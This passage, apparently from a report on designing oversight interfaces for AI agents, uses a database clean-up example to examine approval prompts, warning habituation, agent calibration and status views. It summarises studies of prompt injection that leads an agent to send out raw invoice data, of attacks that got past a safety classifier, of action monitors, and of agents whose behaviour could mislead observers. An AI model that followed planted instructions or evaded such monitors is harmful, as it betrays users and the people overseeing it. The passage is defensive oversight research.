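An engineer answering email in another window won't see the agent's mode, so it also has to appear where she next acts, such as in the approval prompt or the box where she types instructions. A button labelled "Send and start work" in one mode and "Send for planning only" in another would alert an engineer who types "go ahead" thinking that the agent is still drafting. Sound can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Sellen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Monk, in which a sound that depended on the mode cut mode errors by a third.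 However, the sound played with each keystroke, so users heard it only after they had acted.

Permissions should end with the task they were for. If the engineer's permission to delete databases is still active next month, it will apply to a new list that she hasn't seen. Similarly, in Claude Code's VS Code version, choosing bypass, the riskiest mode, from the menu applies only to that conversation. Expiry does add prompts, because each renewal requires one. An expiry time alone could also halt the agent between two deletions while she is at lunch, so it works better as a backstop in case the task never finishes.

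The software also needs to tell the user about every change of mode or permission that she didn't make. When repeated blocks bring back manual approval, the next prompt could read, "The checker blocked three actions in a row, so you are now approving actions yourself. Allowing this one will turn automatic checking back on." It would be better still to have separate buttons for allowing the action and turning automatic checking back on. The software should also tell users when the vendor changes the starting mode. Anthropic shows terminal users a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, but someone used to pressing the keys twice to reach a mode needs the reminder when she presses them.

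Announcements lose their value when there are too many. Air Inter tested a ground-proximity warning system in the 1970s and decided against it, partly because it gave so many false alarms. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg didn't have one. An agent that announced each of its 50 look-ups would give people the same reason to reject its announcements. A change in what it may do without asking should happen only a few times in a run, which is rare enough to justify interrupting her.

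## Presenting one action for approval

Suppose the engineer had let the agent's vague first plan through and started the clean-up 16 days later. The agent has finished its look-ups and wants to delete test-billing, which somebody last read 74 days ago. Most current products would show her a raw command, perhaps with a line of explanation from the agent:

> Allow this command?
>
> `clouddb delete db-7f3a91 --skip-final-copy --yes`
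>
> "Removes an unused test database."
>
> Allow / Deny

To answer properly, she has to know that db-7f3a91 is test-billing, that the command leaves no copy behind, and who uses the database. She thinks about databases and the colleagues who need them, while the command consists of identifiers and options, a gap in meaning that Hutchins and colleagues called semantic distance. The interface can narrow it by showing her the database:

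| Line | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete the database **test-billing** |
| Current use | **Last read 74 days ago by finance-report.** Four reads in the past year, about three months apart |
| Afterwards | The database no longer exists, and any program that reads it will fail |
| Data sent elsewhere | None |
| Undo | Impossible. The command skips the final copy, and there is no backup |
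| Your instruction | "Delete the unused test databases" |
| Agent's reason (unchecked) | "Unused for more than 30 days" |
| If you keep it | The agent leaves test-billing alone and continues with the other steps |

> Keep test-billing / Delete permanently / Other answers

The command can go behind a link for anyone who wants to check it. The last line of the table matters because an overseer who doesn't know what a refusal will do may approve the action just to keep the agent moving.

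Most of these lines would look the same for test-search and test-login, because those deletions are also permanent, serve the same instruction and send no data anywhere. The engineer can learn from such lines how careful to be, but not whether to approve. The line "Last read 74 days ago by finance-report" differs, because nobody has read the other two databases for more than a year. The name is more useful than the number, which on its own looks like disuse. She learns from the name that another team depends on something she took for test data, and whom to ask about it.

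That fact therefore belongs beside the database's name. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 32% said they check the file a request names. For other kinds of action, the designer has to find the corresponding fact, which may be the payee for a payment or the source of the attachment's contents for an email.

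### What the extra facts are worth

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with different amounts of information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so only the file's history shows what is wrong.

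Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

| Prompt | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
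| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The prompt in the bottom row contained the user's exact instruction and a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It included no verdict, so participants had to compare the two themselves.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts, and the effect of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the last two groups differed by 7.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 wrong actions out of 30, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

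The fullest prompt raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76% and lengthened the median decision by 17 seconds. At $120 an hour, that's about 56 cents of the engineer's time. Needless refusals add roughly 30 cents if each costs $5. For a deletion with a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the higher catch rate would prevent another $154 of expected loss. The engineer would probably gain less, because half of the study's actions were wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. But even a tenth of the gain would be worth about $15, and the added time and refusals would cost less than a dollar.

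### Why the agent should not write the facts

The agent wrote the only plain English in the raw prompt. The word "unused" repeats the conclusion that led the agent to propose the deletion, so if that conclusion is wrong, the description will be wrong in the same way. An agent following planted instructions may also describe a harmful action persuasively. Practitioners seem aware of the problem, since 63% of the 115 people surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* expressed doubts about whether agents did what they claimed.

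An ordinary program can fetch the database's name, its last reader and the state of its backups from the cloud provider's records. Anthropic already gives Claude Code's classifier similar facts. Before an upload of code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it looks up what would be lost. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. There's little reason not to show such facts to the person as well.

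Establishing where data came from takes more work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the calls an agent makes instead of relying on the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats all of the agent's inputs as possible sources of the file's contents. This is a cautious assumption, since the agent may have copied nothing from some of them. In a test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 staged violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, and 64% when part of the record was missing.

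Computed facts can therefore mislead too, and people may trust them more because a program produced them. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent. They recommend linking each statement to its evidence and showing where evidence is missing. Suppose the firm's access log goes back only 60 days. A program would correctly report "No reads recorded" for test-billing, and the engineer would delete it. "No reads in the past 60 days; older records unavailable" would at least give her a reason to hesitate.

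The prompt should still include the agent's reason, which shows her which definition of "unused" the agent applied. The reason should come after the facts and be labeled with the agent's name. The prompt should quote her instruction exactly, since an agent's paraphrase might turn "delete the unused test databases" into "delete test-billing, as you asked".

The software also has to run exactly the action she approved. If the command changes after her review, or if finance reads the database while the prompt is still open, her approval should lapse and the prompt should show the new facts.

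### Making people look

None of this helps an engineer who clicks "Delete permanently" by habit. Researchers have tried several ways to break this habit, mostly with security warnings.

One way to reduce habituation to approval prompts is to change their appearance. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. The decline was much smaller when the warning's appearance changed, and a second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, had similar results.

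Brain activity is only indirect evidence about decisions, so several of the same researchers ran a field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps each weekday. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The share of dangerous apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, and from 87% to 76% among those who saw 16 designs in rotation. Varying the design slowed the decline without stopping it. It took users little extra time, although someone had to design all 16 warnings. The students saw only about five warnings a day and their attention partly recovered overnight, whereas an agent can show five prompts in a minute.

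Highlighting the most important field takes even less effort, but the effect wears off. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) began by testing it on people who hadn't seen the dialog before. The dialog asked them to install software from a publisher called "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed it, compared with 39% when the publisher's name appeared in yellow on black.

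In a later experiment, participants repeatedly clicked "Yes" on the same dialog for two and a half minutes. Then the text in its key field changed to an instruction to press "No". The table shows how many participants pressed "No" the first time this instruction appeared.

| Design | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 14% |
| Highlighted field | 15% |
| Animated highlight, with "Yes" locked for five seconds | 59% |
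| Moving the mouse across the field to unlock "Yes" | 58% |
| Retyping the field to unlock "Yes" | 73% |

The five-second lock came with an animation, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement. Longer delays don't seem to help. In a separate experiment with permission requests, doubling the wait to ten seconds reduced approvals of harmless requests as much as approvals of dangerous ones.

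Dialogs stay effective for longer when people have to interact with the field. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied how often the dialog was repeated. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third, but the share didn't fall with the two designs that required interaction. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reported that retyping stayed slow even with practice. Moving the mouse across the text became faster, and in the 2013 experiment the median time for that design fell from 37 seconds at the first attempt to under five.

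In an online study of 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues also took away participants' accumulated bonus if they clicked through a warning they should have heeded. The threat of losing the bonus significantly reduced careless clicks. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers would have caught more dangerous commands if their own work had been at stake.

Aza Raskin argued that retyping a name makes people think only about typing, and the "Miicr0s0ft" experiment partly supports him. Of the 96 people who had to retype the publisher's name, only 8 installed the software and could not identify the publisher afterwards, compared with 44 of the 87 who saw the ordinary dialog. But another 23 of the 96 installed the software and later identified the misspelt name correctly, so retyping had made them read the name, but they still misjudged it.

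Typing "test-billing" would probably help the engineer just as little, because she already knows the name and thinks the database is unused. It would be better to ask her about the fact she's missing, for example by making her answer "Who last read this database?" before the delete button unlocks.

A cognitive forcing function tries to make people reason before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The forcing designs showed the suggestion only after people had made their own decision, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button.

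When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% without them. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. People who had no AI picked it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, forcing made no measurable difference to accuracy. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A designer who chooses between prompts by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick one that helps them catch fewer errors.

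For the clean-up, the interface could list the three databases with their facts and ask the engineer to mark each one "keep" or "delete" before it reveals the agent's choices. She would then read "finance-report" without having already seen the word "unused". The three versions in the experiment didn't differ measurably, so the results give no reason to expect deciding first to work better than a wait. But with deciding first, she would at least spend the time judging the databases.

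Jef Raskin would have objected to most of this. According to *The Humane Interface*, a prompt that changes every time would prevent the habit, but it would also annoy people and distract them from their task. But his remedy, undo, isn't available for test-billing, and the engineer hasn't yet considered whether to delete it, so the prompt should draw her attention to that question. Even Aza Raskin accepts in *A List Apart* that annoyance and extra work matter little for something as rare as deleting a game character.

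The extra effort is therefore worthwhile for the three deletions, but it would be excessive for the 50 look-ups. The controls for refusing and stopping should stay in the same place and look the same every time, because habit helps when using them.

### Answers other than yes and no

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, reports that commercial agents offer little between constant requests and leaving the decision to another AI model, whose judgement the user can't always control. A single prompt can offer more than these two options.

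A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the engineer clicks "Deny" under the raw command, the agent may assume that only the command was refused and delete the database with a script instead. Choosing "Keep test-billing" rules out deleting the database by any method. The software can enforce that choice by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete that database.

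Editing lets her change the action directly instead of describing the change in a chat. She could tick "Save a copy first", which would make a permanent deletion reversible. The prompt must then update its facts, including where the copy will go and who can read it. If she'd rather not work out the change herself, she can ask for another way, and the agent might propose moving the database to cheaper storage.

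"Allow once" should cover only this command on this database. The usual alternative, "Don't ask again", covers actions she hasn't seen. A safer option is to allow actions within limits, such as "Delete test databases that nobody has read for a year, until this task ends." The interface should list the databases the limit currently covers, test-search and test-login, so that she can check it against real cases. People may still choose poor limits. Standing rules gave Yan's participants no extra protection, though those rules covered much broader categories of action.

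The engineer should probably hand the decision about test-billing to a colleague. The engineer can't know whether finance still needs its quarterly report, but the access log shows who does. The colleague should receive the same facts, and the database should stay until someone answers. If silence counted as consent, the database could be lost because someone in finance was on holiday.

Each extra answer also takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues gave their participants only "approve" and "deny", so their results don't show whether more choices improve decisions. It seems sensible to keep two buttons in view and put the other answers one click away. One of those could be "I'll do it myself". A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asks an agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is sound, prefers to do it by hand. The engineer would then open the list of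 databases and look at test-billing before deleting it.

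## Showing uncertainty

An engineer who delegates a database clean-up does so to avoid examining every database, so the interface has to show her which of the agent's conclusions are doubtful. Otherwise she won't know that she should inspect test-billing herself. A sentence such as "I'm 90% sure these databases are unused" doesn't help her much. She can't tell whether the uncertainty is about what she meant by "unused" or about who reads the databases. She also doesn't know how often the agent is right when it reports 90%.

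### What the agent is unsure of

An agent can be unsure of what the user wants, what is true, or whether an action will work. For example, a database that someone reads once a quarter may or may not count as "unused", depending on what the engineer wants. No log contains the answer, so the agent should ask her if a wrong guess would do more harm than interrupting her.

Whether anyone still reads test-billing is a question of fact, so the agent needs evidence, such as a longer stretch of the access log or an answer from the finance team. Asking the engineer "Is test-billing unused?" would be a mistake, because she has never heard of the quarterly report and would probably say yes. The agent would then treat her guess as confirmation.

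The agent may also be unsure whether the firm could restore a database from a saved copy. It can run a trial by copying test-search, restoring the copy under another name and comparing it with the original. But a trial has to be able to resolve the uncertainty. If the agent blocked access to test-billing for a week to see whether anyone complained, nobody would, because the finance team isn't due to read it for another 33 days.

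*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes agents as repeatedly deciding during a run whether to act, gather evidence, verify results or seek help. A single confidence score combines the agent's uncertainty about these decisions, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to answer a question, look at a log or request a test.

### People check less after answering questions

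Clarifying questions have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and followed the answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although it had to be installed within one week.

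People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%, and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 61%. The gap between the two acceptance rates was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general without making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

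People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. The assistant also tailored its recommendations to people's answers, so the study can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a better-fitting recommendation.

Suppose the agent asks the engineer, "Should I save a copy of test-billing before deleting it?" After answering, she may feel that she has dealt with test-billing, although she was never asked whether to delete it. The agent should first settle whether to delete the database at all. If it does ask about copies first, the next screen could show what her answer left open: "You chose to save a copy. Nobody has confirmed that test-billing is unused."

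### How well agents predict their own success

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. The table shows two invented agents that each make 100 claims at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right, well-calibrated agent | Right, overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

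The overconfident agent's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15, 25 and 20 percentage points at the three confidence levels. The average gap, 20 points, is its expected calibration error, which researchers usually write as 0.20. A level with more claims would count for more in the average.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents judge their own work on 100 programming tasks. After one agent changed the code, a second agent running on the same model inspected the change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

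| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so they couldn't settle their doubts by testing it. These models are also about a year old, and newer ones complete more tasks of this kind, so the gaps may have narrowed. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Claude models did improve.

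Kaddour and colleagues reduced the reviewing agent's calibration error by telling it to look for bugs. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 with the GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 with Claude. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new information out of its output, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. But the GPT model's estimates fell by about as much for changes that worked as for changes that didn't, so they were no more useful for deciding which changes to inspect.

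Calibration alone doesn't help with that decision. An agent that completes 35% of its tasks and predicts 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer can't use its predictions to find the failures. The agent also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Researchers often measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviews scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on this measure.

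Models do better on factual questions, where *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical scores of 0.70 to 0.85. Scores in that range still leave a lot of overlap between right and wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of its correct ones.

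A confidence meter that updates during the run would be no more dependable. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates when runs were a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell more in runs that succeeded (by 46 points) than in runs that failed (by 38). By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through a task.

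Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent by comparing its confidence at each step with whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an estimate would be most useful before the work starts, when the engineer can still choose to do the task herself.

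### Sixty steps at 98%

Even an accurate figure for each step can give the wrong impression of a whole run. If each of 60 independent steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98^60, or about 30%. For a 90% chance of a flawless run, each step would need about a 99.8% chance of being right. An engineer who saw "98%" beside every step would probably not guess that the run was more likely than not to contain an error.

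This calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't make errors in other steps more or less likely. Suppose instead that an agent misreads the request in 2% of its runs and then gets all 60 steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in its other runs. Each step still has a 98% chance of being right, and the average number of wrong steps per run is still 1.2, but the chance of a flawless run is now 98%. The engineer therefore can't work out the chance of a flawless run from the figures for single steps.

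Real errors often share a cause. A mistake in the definition of "unused", for example, could affect all three deletions that rest on it. Errors can also spread, since an agent that wrongly records test-billing as unused may copy the mistake into the shared inventory. The agent corrects other errors during the run. If it mistypes a database's name, the cloud provider returns an error message and the agent tries again, so the run can succeed despite the wrong step.

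Different models can share errors too. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work started, whether each task would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Three agents that each report 90% confidence may therefore be little more reliable than one.

An interface can show directly that several uncertainties share a cause. It could display the definition once, with the note "All three deletions depend on this," instead of putting a percentage beside each deletion. The engineer would then know that checking this one assumption matters more than checking dozens of look-ups.

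### Numbers, hedges and highlights

*U-Lens* (2026) distinguishes between uncertainty expressed in numbers, graphics and words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested what readers learn from words by asking people to judge whether language models' answers were correct. Discrimination scores, which measure how well correct answers are distinguished from incorrect ones, were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities but only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers.

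The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". But people who then had to answer the questions themselves didn't become more accurate. Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of length is still a reason not to answer an engineer's doubts with a longer explanation.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges in an AI system's answers affected people's accuracy on yes-or-no medical questions, half of which the system answered wrongly. People got 64% right when the system never hedged and 73% when some of its answers began with a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" gave 68%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over no hedging. People who worked without the system got 74%,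 so first-person hedges only brought users back to about the accuracy they would have had without it.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of the time when it began "I'm quite sure it's". An agent that varied its phrases for style would therefore accidentally change how much people relied on it.

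People interpret confidence percentages differently, even though percentages look more precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to. "90% sure these are unused" is similarly ambiguous, since the 90% could apply to each database or to the whole list.

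Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, with different displays of confidence or sources. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.62 they gave answers marked as low-confidence. No type of display clearly changed these ratings more than another. The experiment recorded people's impressions of a screenshot, so it doesn't show what they would do if their own data were at risk.

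Highlighting can direct attention to one part of a result. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers faulty code written by an early OpenAI model. One version highlighted the words and symbols that the model had been least likely to generate. Another highlighted those that programmers were most likely to change, based on watching nine other programmers correct the same code.

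People took an average of 8.6 minutes when likely edits were highlighted, compared with 9.3 minutes without highlights and 9.6 when the highlights marked code to which the model gave a low probability. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. People shown likely edits changed 65% of the highlighted code, whereas people without highlights changed 47% of the same passages. Neither kind of highlight significantly improved accuracy, and highlighting low-probability code had no measurable benefit. A model may give a variable's name a low probability simply because many names would do, while the real error is a "1" that should be "-1".

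Showing people more detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with an AI model's help. Shading individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. A diagram that scored each step of the model's reasoning didn't raise agreement, but people opened a source link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 66% with every display, including the one that showed no uncertainty. The model was often overconfident when it was wrong, which may be why showing its uncertainty didn't help.

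The result from Vasconcelos and colleagues is more promising for an oversight interface, because their useful highlights marked what a person might need to change. In the clean-up, the interface would highlight the 30-day limit. The model might assign a low probability to an unusual database name, but the engineer would have no reason to correct it.

### Showing where the doubt comes from

A perfectly calibrated percentage can still leave out what the engineer needs to know. Suppose the firm has 100 test databases, of which 86 are unused and 14 each have one reader, who comes back every 91 days. The agent searches the last 30 days of the access log and finds no reads of the 86 unused databases or of about 9 of the other 14. About 95 databases therefore look unused, and 86 of those, or about 90%, are.

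So "90% sure" would be an honest estimate for any database on that list. Given only that figure, the engineer could accept or reject the risk but wouldn't know how to reduce it. If the interface instead showed "No reads in 30 days; quarterly jobs would not appear", she would know what the search could have missed. She wouldn't need to know about the finance report, only that firms often run quarterly reports. She could ask for a search of the last 120 days, which would show that all 14 had been read.

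An agent that can name such a cheap check should run it before asking her to worry. The interface should reserve her attention for doubts the agent can't settle safely by itself. After the longer search, it could show this for two of the databases:

| Evidence about use | test-search | test-billing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in the past 120 days | None found | Contradicts "unused": finance-report read it 58 days ago |
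| Reports scheduled elsewhere in the firm | Not checked: the agent has no access | Not checked: the agent has no access |
| Check that would settle the question | Search the firm's report schedule | Ask finance whether it still needs the data |

"None found", "not checked" and "contradicts" might all lower a confidence score by the same amount, but they call for different responses. If the search found nothing, the engineer needs to know what it covered. If the agent didn't check a source, somebody may need to check it. If evidence contradicts the agent's conclusion, the deletion should wait until somebody explains that evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise concluded that reviewers need to see what an agent looked for but didn't find, and which sources it never examined, because a record of completed steps doesn't show these gaps.

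The agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, so it won't warn about quarterly jobs if it never considered them. As with approval prompts, an ordinary program should therefore fill in the parts of the display that don't require judgement, such as "Searched 30 of the 365 days available". The engineer could then notice the short search even if the agent didn't flag it.

None of these experiments compared showing a percentage with stating the source of an agent's uncertainty. The closest evidence is the experiment on approval prompts, where people approved far fewer wrong actions when they saw the relevant facts. Listing assumptions barely improved the accuracy of reviewers' verdicts, but naming a check at least gives the engineer a way to act on the uncertainty.

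If every one of the 60 actions came with a caveat, the engineer would soon become habituated and ignore them all. Hedging also has a downside for the vendor. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person.

The interface should therefore interrupt her only with a doubt that could change her decision. If the agent is unsure how to spell an owner's name in a label, it can note that in the log, because she can correct the label later. The doubt about test-billing belongs beside the delete button. The warning there should be specific, such as "Finance-report read this database 58 days ago", which would appear beside only one of the three databases. A general warning such as "The log may not show every use" would be true of all three, and she would learn to skip it.

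## Following, stopping and undoing a run

The engineer sees a warning beside the delete button only when the agent asks her something. Between questions the agent works alone, often for several minutes, and she has to decide whether to watch. In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 10 of 12 daily users said they often watched their agents to catch errors. One had seen an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But they mostly couldn't follow the trace, the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. One user often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

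### Behaviour that reveals the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined legibility mathematically. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together, an observer who already knows the goal expects the hand to take the shortest path, so a straight reach is predictable. For the first half of that reach, though, the hand could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings out to the left first, an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it sooner. The swing is more legible but less predictable than the straight reach, and the paper's experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

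Their measure starts from the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal at each moment, based on the movement so far. Legibility is the weighted average of that probability over the whole motion:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(true goal, given the motion up to t) ÷ Σ w(t)

For a motion that lasts T seconds, the weight w(t) is T − t. Early moments count most because an observer who infers the goal early has more time to respond.

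The engineer knows that the agent is looking for unused databases, but she can't see whether it is about to choose test-billing. Suppose the agent could do its look-ups in either of two orders. It could collect every database's name, then every size, then every access log, and reach its conclusions at the end. Or it could finish one database at a time, starting with the likely deletions, and mark each one "keep" or "delete". The table gives invented probabilities that she would assign to the agent deleting test-billing at five points in the run.

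| Point in the run | Weight | By type of look-up | By database, likely deletions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 53% | 77% |

She knows the same thing by the end in either order, but the second gives her most of the run to object. Grouping by database isn't enough, because if the agent reached test-billing only at the fourth point, the average would drop to 59%.

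The comparison with robots has limits. People know what an efficient reach looks like because they have watched hands reach for things all their lives, but few know what an efficient series of database look-ups looks like. The robot also has only two cups to choose between, while an agent may have many possible goals. Finally, the measure depends on somebody watching from the start, and the engineer may be answering email.

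Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggerating a robot's motion helped novices read its intent up to a point, but further exaggeration confused them and made them less confident about the goal. An agent that ran extra look-ups just to signal its intentions would probably have the same effect, and would waste time. More seriously, the same mathematics can be extended to produce misleading motion, as Dragan (2015) showed in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*. An agent following planted instructions could examine test-search at length and then delete something else. The engineer therefore still needs limits that the software enforces, even if a legible order makes an honest agent easier to follow.

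### What to show at a glance

Mica Endsley, who studied pilots, described situation awareness as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. According to the research reviewed in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but also reduces situation awareness, and people then recover less well when the automation fails. Delegating the clean-up likewise reduces the engineer's situation awareness.

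To keep up, she would have to remember the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that designers did not build current interfaces to support that load on memory. A status view can do the remembering for her:

| Question | Status view |
|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Delete test databases that nobody has read for 30 days |
| What is it doing now? | Preparing to delete test-search (step 3 of 3) |
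| What has changed? | 5 labels and 2 inventory entries. Nothing deleted yet |
| What is blocked? | The agent has no access to the firm's report schedule |
| What permanent action comes next? | Deletion of test-search, then test-login and test-billing, each after your approval |

The last line covers what the agent has yet to do, a part of situation awareness that progress bars leave out. A bar at 80% shows how much the agent has done, but the engineer also needs to know that the remaining 20% contains all three deletions. When she comes back after 20 minutes, the view should highlight what has changed since she last looked.

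More information can also make overseeing an agent harder. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* tested Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own that lists decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests directions to explore. The 16 participants felt less distracted with it and noticed things they had failed to specify. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how suggestions related to the run, especially suggestions about work several steps ahead. A status view should therefore stay close to the current step, except to show the next permanent action.

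### Watching agents on manipulative pages

Some web pages use dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice dark patterns when supervising an agent. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on these sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

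Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues' figures show that supervision helped in 10 tasks, made no difference in 4 and made things worse in 2, although they write that it helped in 14.

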